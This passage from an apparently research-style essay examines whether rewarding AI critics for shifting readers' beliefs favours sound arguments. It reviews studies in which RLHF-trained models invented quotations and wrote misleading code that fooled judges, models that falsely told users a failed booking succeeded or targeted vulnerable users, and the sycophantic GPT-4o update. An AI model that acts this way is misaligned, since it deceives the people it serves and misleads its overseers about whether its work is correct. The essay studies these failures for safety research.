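| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group. Five raised their forecasts for substantive reasons, four lowered them, and one raised it only to correct a typo. Among the concerned, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, and nearly all of that came from the concerned group. In log odds it shrank by only about a twelfth, and the skeptics contributed more than a third of that, because their median's rise from 0.10% to 0.12% multiplied the odds by 1.2.

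Many participants didn't attribute even this small shift to the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond to it. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited policy responses. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing down AI research now seemed more feasible. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there is no control group to show how far their forecasts would have moved in those weeks anyway. An analyst with only the before and after numbers could easily have credited the skeptics' arguments with a five-point drop that was largely due to the news.

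### Were the arguments weak, or already familiar?

If the arguments were weak, then small shifts were the right response, and the measure worked. This explanation fits the Open Philanthropy contest fairly well, since the judges found some of the winners' arguments much more compelling than others. It fits the collaboration less well, because weak arguments don't explain why both sides remained so confident. Their final medians, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of more than 150. If neither side had strong arguments, at least one was much more confident than its arguments could justify, and eight weeks of hearing objections should have revealed this.

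Perhaps the readers already knew the arguments. Even an excellent objection shouldn't change the mind of someone who has already taken it into account. Beckstead wrote that he had found several reviews of a well-known report on AI risk helpful, but that none of them would have won a large prize. Open Philanthropy's judges, who worked on these questions professionally, had presumably seen most of the arguments before, as had the concerned participants in the collaboration.

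Familiarity with the arguments is a weaker explanation for why the skeptics moved so little. They were more likely to learn something new, and the organizers gave them extra reading on the case for concern, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, though, so this wasn't their first encounter with the arguments. A clean test would need readers who had never seen them.

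If familiarity is the main cause, scoring critics by shifts rewards novelty as well as soundness. An objection that convinced everybody ten years ago would score zero today, and a mediocre new one would beat it. A study could reduce this problem by asking readers beforehand which objections they already know and leaving out shifts on those, because a zero from someone who has already accepted an objection isn't evidence about its quality.

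### Stubborn readers, or readers with little room to move?

The skeptics' shifts were small partly because their starting credences were low, though stubbornness may also have contributed. A rational reader can't expect her credence to rise on average. If she starts at 0.1%, she can have at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or more, because a higher chance would put her expected credence above 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the skeptics' expected shifts would therefore have been small even if the skeptics had been perfectly open-minded.

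In a survey at the end of the project, each group's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other group had written, which showed that both sides had been listening. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the skeptics expected their credence to rise from 0.1% to about 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In log odds, that is nearly twice the alignment researcher's shift. But the skeptics were only predicting their own behavior, and people who resist an argument today might also find reasons to resist the evidence later.

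Experts are also stubborn in debates that aren't about the distant future. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group described smaller gains, such as learning when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. These self-reports are a crude measure, but they suggest that small shifts are common even when opponents can collect data together.

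Readers' stubbornness does more harm when it is selective. If a reader discounts every critique by half, she still ranks them correctly, so a study could compare critics by using the same readers for all of them. But if she accepts minor objections and resists any that threaten her main conclusion, she gives the lowest scores to the critiques that matter most. Rosenberg and colleagues say motivated reasoning may have influenced their participants, which they can't rule out from their data. Karger saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100, but nobody has run the longer study.

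### Differences that no single critique reaches

The researchers found more support for the idea that the two groups had different worldviews. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

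The two groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause at least one of a broader set of very bad outcomes within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. A critique could hardly have changed the skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe by convincing them that AI would become very capable this century, because most of them already believed that.

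The search for cruxes gives a rough idea of how far one piece of information can narrow a disagreement. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 candidates, and the researchers collected forecasts on 33 that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was the evaluator's finding on self-copying AI. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once, so cruxes that barely narrow the gap separately might narrow it much more together.

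Sometimes the two sides, or even people on the same side, disagreed about whether a piece of evidence made an AI catastrophe more or less likely. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no effect. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. If a critic proved that such growth was coming, the average shift in opinion could be close to zero even though most readers had changed their minds.

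For this reason, researchers studying critiques should recruit readers with different worldviews and report each group's shifts separately. They could also ask readers about both the claim a critique directly attacks and the final conclusion. A skeptic might accept a strong argument that advanced AI would seek power and still think that killing every human is very hard. Their opinion would then shift a lot on power-seeking but hardly at all on extinction.

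People's worldviews also affect whose changes of mind they treat as evidence. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. For the concerned group, this was one of the most informative questions. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said it wouldn't change their forecasts. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he saw no clear reason to follow them if they changed their minds. He would therefore treat a critique's success in persuading them as almost no evidence that it was sound.

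## Does training a model for human approval make it convincing but wrong?

The people who argued in those contests and debates had a few weeks or months to persuade their readers. An AI critic trained on readers' reactions would get thousands of attempts, and if unsound critiques sometimes scored well, it might learn to write more of them. Researchers have tested something similar on tasks where they knew the correct answers, and the best-known test is now disputed.

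*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, without anybody intending it. The paper calls this unintended sophistry. Most earlier studies deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead people, so they didn't show whether it would happen by accident.

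### Two tasks with known answers

The first task was to answer reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task was to solve programming problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the unit tests for its problem, 34 on average. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output.

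For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned to predict how people in an earlier experiment rated arguments about the same kind of question. The other learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. People checking a program in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

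The final judges were 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task, all of whom had passed a training round. They had ten minutes per program and three minutes per reading question, and although they could consult the text, that was far too little time to read it all. Each judge chose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as real probabilities, because the bonuses discouraged judges from answering 50%. Judges answered only once, so the experiment measured approval but not changes in confidence.

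| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rise in approval | 6.0% | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than random guessing.

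The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges took to be right. In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that this rate increased by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS after RLHF. These figures are percentage points, as the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The researchers calculated the rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, roughly a hundred of the 250 questions in each task.

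A higher false-positive rate makes approval weaker evidence. In the task-specific reading setup, the rate was 41% before training and 65% afterwards. Even if judges had approved every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 2.4 before training (1/0.41) and 1.5 afterwards (1/0.65).

At least 71% of the judges in each setup made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The judges also didn't stop trying. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF than on those it wrote before.

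Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased far less than with training for human approval. But on the reading task, many judges chose "unsure" because this training rewarded only the right answer, not the explanation.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Wen and colleagues read the judges' comments to learn what had fooled them. One question was about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, and the model got it wrong both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it gave a general argument with no evidence. Afterwards, it invented a quotation full of precise figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. The judge agreed with the later answer and cited its statistics.

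Other answers relied on selective quotation. In one story, the Belphins who rule the Earth are robots, but the model's answer was that they were an alien race, and it quoted fragments that made them sound alien. The judge who saw the version written before RLHF noticed that its quotation didn't support the answer, but the trained model's fragments convinced the other judge. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before RLHF, an argument might start in favor of answer A and end in favor of B, which made it easy to catch.

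In one pair of faulty programs, the one written before training passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a judge wrote. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the judge wrote. Its nested loops and lack of helper functions also made it harder to follow, so the judge had to rely on testing. The trained model wrote fewer of the lines that judges tended to check first, such as one that might read past the end of a list. This fits the prediction by researchers at the AI Security Institute that training on approval mostly leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

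### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows models misleading people under standard training. They had planned to build on the work, and they reproduced the part of the reading result that needs no human judges. Then they noticed that their trained models almost always gave the same letter, either A or B, whatever the question. The starting model that the original team released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

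They read the code and found that it cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They then used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts and check whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. For about 86 to 88% of the examples, it didn't.

The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story. It couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, or a correct answer from one that was only plausible. For most questions, the model in training couldn't find out the answer and the reward model couldn't penalize it for guessing, so the obvious way to earn more reward was to guess and then invent convincing support.

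The programming task had a milder version of this problem. The code cut off about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, with three main changes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. (Elsewhere they describe the rise as 36% to 70%.) The reward also rose, so approval and accuracy increased together on this task.

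To find out how much the missing text mattered, the researchers ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement to about 70%.

But the ablation also weakens one of their conclusions. They write that the missing information accounts entirely for the reward hacking (rising reward with falling accuracy) in this setup. Yet when they removed the information again, accuracy didn't fall. So the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and they didn't test these separately. One possible explanation is that the new prompts told the reward model to distrust any quotation not marked as a word-for-word match with the story, which could have reduced the reward for inventing evidence.

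Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than unintended sophistry. It excludes a model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more convincing, which is what the original experiment tested for. They didn't rerun the human study, and only human judges could have detected such a model.

The same gap affects the successful rerun. Nobody knows whether the model became more accurate overall while its remaining errors became harder to catch. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong before training and judges approve 41% of those, so about 20 wrong answers get through. If training cuts the wrong answers to 28 but judges now approve 65% of them, about 18 get through. Users would be much better off with the new model, even though its mistakes would be more convincing.

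### Was the sophistry unintended?

The version of the re-examination posted on LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original authors. They point out that they never prompted or trained the model to deceive, and that no reward function rewarded deception itself. They deliberately used flawed reward models to study the effects of flawed supervision. They consider it fair to call the effect on human judges unintended, because fooling a reward model is quite different from fooling a person, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

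On realism, they reply that hiding the story imitates a human judge who has no time to check a long text, and that earlier debate experiments on the same stories also kept the full text from their judges. They add that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still face it. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also complain that the original paper never mentions these design choices. A table in its appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of it, so readers couldn't have worked out from the table what happened.

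"Unintended" seems fair in the narrow sense that nobody asked for deception. The claim that the reading experiment followed standard practice is much harder to defend, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a text would normally let both models read it. The 24-point increase is therefore weak evidence of what RLHF does when the evaluator is reasonably well informed.

The measurements on human judges are still valuable. A model learned to score well with a reward model that had no access to the truth, and what it learned also persuaded people who had the text in front of them. This wasn't guaranteed, since many tricks that earn high scores from a reward model look absurd to a person.

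The programming result is also more reliable than the reading result. The programming reward came from running real tests, so a correct program could always earn it, but so could a program that passed only the two easiest cases. In the forum version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect on this task. Nobody has rerun the experiment with the truncation fixed.

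Both sides agree that approval is an unreliable sign of correctness when the evaluator lacks the information to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. They disagree about how often evaluators are in that position during real training.

### Training on users' reactions

Users are often in that position. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, and it soon learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather. Carroll also co-wrote the re-examination, so its criticisms hardly come from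 a skeptic about the general risk.

In another scenario, which resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Other language models played the users, so these experiments show what behavior training can produce but provide little evidence of how many real people would reward such behavior. A critic could in principle learn the same kind of targeting, and the average shift in opinion across all readers would hardly reveal it.

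Meta ran a version of this experiment with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot that weren't trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts each version received. The researchers then trained the chatbot on this reward combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell and its tone became more bubbly. Han and colleagues also report that with too much training on hearts, the chatbot kept ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

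The study didn't test whether the replies became less accurate, but it gives a real example of a measure that worked well on ordinary outputs and less well once Meta trained a model on it.

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early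 assessment and didn't publish a test that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But most of the company's formal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

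### What would happen to a critic trained on credence shifts?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when optimizing a reward makes an unwanted behavior more common. They apply it to models that agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics holds for any behavior, including writing unsound critiques. Let *p* be the share of a critic's output that is unsound before training, *r* the reward for a critique (here, how far it lowers readers' credence) and *β* the strength of the training. Under idealized training,

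share after − share before = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) among unsound critiques, *m*₀ is the same average among sound ones, and *Z* is the average over all of them. Unsound critiques become more common exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

Weak training improves the critic if sound critiques shift readers' opinions further on average than unsound ones do. With strong training, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few very persuasive unsound critiques can make the critic worse, even if most unsound critiques persuade nobody.

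The same thing happens with a simpler method that Shapira and colleagues also analyze, in which a developer generates *N* drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 80% of a critic's drafts are sound and would each lower readers' credence by 0.20. Another 18% are unsound and not very persuasive, and would each lower it by 0.10. The last 2% are unsound but very persuasive, and would each lower it by 0.60.

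| Drafts per critique | Unsound share of chosen critiques | Average drop in credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.55 |

With three drafts, sound critiques usually beat the feeble ones, and the critic improves. With fifty, the drafts usually include a brilliant but unsound critique, which always wins. A developer who watched only the average drop in credence would see steady progress from the first row to the last. The numbers are invented, and the outcome depends heavily on whether such critiques exist and how rare they are. But a developer who tested the method with three drafts would have got an encouraging result that didn't reveal the problem at fifty.

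To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with the user. This is practical because anyone can see whether an answer agrees with the user without knowing who is right. Unsound critiques have no such visible sign, and a developer who could reliably detect and penalize them wouldn't need credence shifts.

When experts judge an objection to the alignment proposal, no text exists that would settle whether the objection is right, so they are partly in the position of the reward model that had to grade arguments about a story it hadn't read. Withholding the story makes the reading experiment a poor guide to ordinary RLHF but a better guide to training a critic on conceptual questions. The comparison is limited because experts can check whether a cited result exists, whether the critique describes the proposal correctly and whether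 each step follows from the last, while the reward model had little to go on except how plausible the argument sounded.

Readers should therefore have the sources and enough time to check them. Three minutes with a long text was evidently too little. The critic also needs good information, because if it can't work out where a proposal fails, it can only improve its score by arguing more persuasively. The rerun gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model, and the ablation withheld it from both. Nobody has tested giving it to only one of them. The more important case is probably a well-informed critic writing for poorly informed readers, because AI critics may come to know more than the experts who read them.

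Developers could also have a second critic argue the opposite side, or train the critic on a judge's ratings of its critiques instead of on readers' reported credences. It would be simpler to include some positions whose truth is already known and reward the critic for being right about those. The models that Wen and colleagues trained only on correctness answered more questions correctly, but they often left their judges unsure. A critic trained that way might find real flaws but fail to explain them well enough for the alignment researcher to act on them.

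## Are the most persuasive AI arguments less accurate?

Researchers have already built AI systems that are rewarded for changing people's minds, though these systems argue about politics instead of writing critiques. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) had 19 language models argue with UK adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

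The paper reports 76,977 participants across three studies, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants answered three questions about a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, and answered the questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points.

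To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim. A version of the same model with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages, and their averaged scores correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was one of the more accurate models, so we can be less sure that the ratings are as reliable for other models' messages.

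The study measured agreement with a policy, a question with no accepted right answer. It can therefore show that an argument contained false statements, but not that the argument moved anyone away from the truth.

### Rewarding a model for changed opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training a model to persuade. In one, they fine-tuned a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study so that it would imitate them. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Shapira and colleagues analyzed the same kind of selection.

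In Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint, imitation had no significant effect on persuasiveness. Choosing among drafts added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of Meta's open Llama models. The gain was largest for a small model that can run on a laptop, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9. This is presumably the source of the "as much as 51%" in the paper's abstract. For the leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models' drafts may be too similar for selection to help much.

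The choice of prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation, and the most effective one told the model to present facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a prompt that just asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the user's moral values or listening at length before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point.

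The more persuasive prompts also produced more factual claims. Across prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, with a wide 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

### What happened to accuracy

Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in accuracy.

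Choosing drafts by their predicted persuasiveness reduced the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 reduced its accuracy by 12.5 points and made it 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so this comparison doesn't show that trying to make the model more persuasive caused the drop in accuracy.

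The four commercial models in the third study don't line up neatly either:

| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 89% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 76% |

xAI's Grok-3 was the least accurate of the four but only slightly more persuasive than the most accurate one. Among the open models that the researchers had trained in a uniform way, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 1.8 points more persuasion and 5 points more accuracy. So whether accuracy falls as persuasion rises seems to depend on how developers make models more persuasive.

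Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The persuasive effect rises from 9.4 points to 15.9, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%. False claims therefore rise from roughly one in an average conversation to nearly seven in a highly persuasive one, and true claims rise from about 5 to 16.

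### Did the false claims do the persuading?

These results fit two explanations. Falsehoods might persuade people because a model can invent exactly the evidence its argument needs. Or the number of claims might persuade people, and a model that produces many claims might run out of facts it can state reliably and start making errors. Hackenburg and colleagues favor the second explanation, in which inaccuracy is a by-product.

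Part of their evidence is an experiment in which they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, which is one extra falsehood every four conversations if each conversation contains ten claims. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, an experiment with such a small difference in accuracy would probably have missed it.

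The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. More inaccurate claims did not go with significantly more persuasion in any of the studies. In the third study, a typical claim added 0.31 points, but an inaccurate one added 0.30 points less than an accurate one, or almost nothing. This counts against the idea that lies are especially persuasive. However, the comparison is between whole models and prompts, and a model that gets its facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways. This was very likely a problem with the tiny models in the first study.

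Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) again counted claims and rated their accuracy in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with less comforting results about how people react to false claims. Across 13 experimental conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few conditions, the gap between those percentages isn't strong evidence. But accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

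The two projects got different results on whether false claims persuade less than true ones, but neither found that false claims persuade more. Even equal persuasiveness would be a problem for anyone who judges critics by how far they shift readers' opinions. A critic could then score better by adding claims without checking them, and the size of the shift would not reveal this.

### Experts who lost to AI at persuading

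The experts in the 2026 study were the persuaders. The audience was ordinary people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, so the study didn't measure how easily AI can persuade experts. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, got paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so an AI system doesn't have to be less accurate than people to be more persuasive.

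The researchers then let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The debaters went on to make about 50% more claims, but they weren't significantly more persuasive. In another condition, the AI had to write messages of about 55 words and wait around 92 seconds before sending each one, much like a debater. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

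That restriction reduced the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The researchers acknowledge that slower messages may also give people more time to think of objections. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

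A confident tone might also explain the AI's advantage. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model was more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade, and linked this to its use of maximizers, words such as "completely" that express total conviction. But in the 2026 study the AI used fewer maximizers than the humans, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its advantage. Banning emphatic language would therefore probably not be enough to make how far readers change their minds a fair measure of how good a critic's reasons are.

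The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. In the 2025 paper, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Most of these people had spent only 9 to 14 minutes on a political question they may never have thought about again. A researcher deciding whether to abandon a project has more at stake, and would probably go back and check the argument.

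A critique is also usually read as a text rather than discussed in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word AI-written message moved people by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation moved them about 3 points more. The problem therefore extends beyond chatbots, although conversations had the largest effects.

### Arguing for conclusions that are false

People on both sides of a policy dispute can usually cite plenty of true facts, which may be why the models didn't need false ones. To test whether truth gives an argument an advantage, researchers need conclusions known to be true or false.

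Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for and against conspiracy theories. They conclude that people are not inherently more resistant to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them. Truth still had some advantages. Arguments against the theories produced more large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for them. Arguments against the theories also strongly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for them had little effect on the posts.

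When the researchers told a model to provide only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. False claims seem to have contributed to the persuasion in this case, presumably because true facts rarely support a false theory well. The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully, in which case the lack of false claims explains only part of the drop.

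This suggests that fact-checking would limit a critic's persuasiveness most when the critic is wrong, which is what someone judging critics would want. It would be less useful for the objection to the alignment proposal, that a model might learn to be honest only where it expects to be checked, because that objection contains almost no facts to look up. If the objection is unsound, it is probably because its reasons don't support its conclusion.

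### Sounding convincing and winning by the rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to measure reasoning separately from how convincing it sounds. Thirteen computer science students and nine versions of three language models held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare.

The debates followed formal rules. Software labeled each sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking for a reason, giving one or conceding a point. A debater lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers read pairs of short excerpts and chose which speaker was more persuasive. The researchers turned each set of results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every debater *i* a strength *θᵢ* such that

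P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*θᵢ*) / (e^(*θᵢ*) + e^(*θⱼ*))

All nine AI versions ranked above all 13 humans for persuasiveness. A student came first under the formal rules but 15th for persuasiveness. Humans took five of the top ten places under those rules (the paper's text gives six, but its table shows five). The two AI versions that readers found most persuasive, which could retrieve examples from a database of arguments, came 13th and 14th under the rules.

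The two rankings put 143 of the 231 pairs of debaters in the same order and 88 in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 115 pairs, and with only 22 debaters, they would agree at least this well by chance about one time in sixteen. Robinson and colleagues call the agreement moderate but report no significance tests, and it could easily be weaker than that.

The formal ranking is a doubtful measure of good reasoning, so the disagreement between the rankings doesn't show that readers were fooled. Each AI debater, rather than a neutral judge, decided whether it had conceded. A model could therefore avoid defeat by refusing to concede, however bad its arguments were, or lose by admitting a good point. One highly ranked model never debated a human. The crowdworkers also read only four turns of each debate, while the formal result depended on the whole debate.

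The crowdworkers also often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging 42 judgements for every pair of debaters makes the overall ranking less sensitive to this disagreement. Rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers were nearly identical to the overall ranking, although it includes each group's judgements. But with agreement this low, any one reader's verdict is nearly worthless as a measure of how persuasive a text is. A study with three or four experts per critique would have far fewer judgements to average, and if those experts disagreed as much as these crowdworkers did, a different panel could produce a completely different ranking of critics.

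## Does expertise protect a reader from a convincing but wrong critique?

The AI systems in the persuasion experiments argued with members of the public. Anyone judging critiques by credence shifts would want expert readers instead, in the hope that experts notice bad arguments. To test how well experts notice mistakes, researchers have planted errors in papers for journal reviewers and given doctors wrong advice about cases with known answers. Expertise usually helped, but often not enough to protect them.

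### Errors that reviewers missed

Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three test papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In an earlier experiment at the same journal, 221 reviewers read a paper with eight planted errors. The median reviewer found two, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

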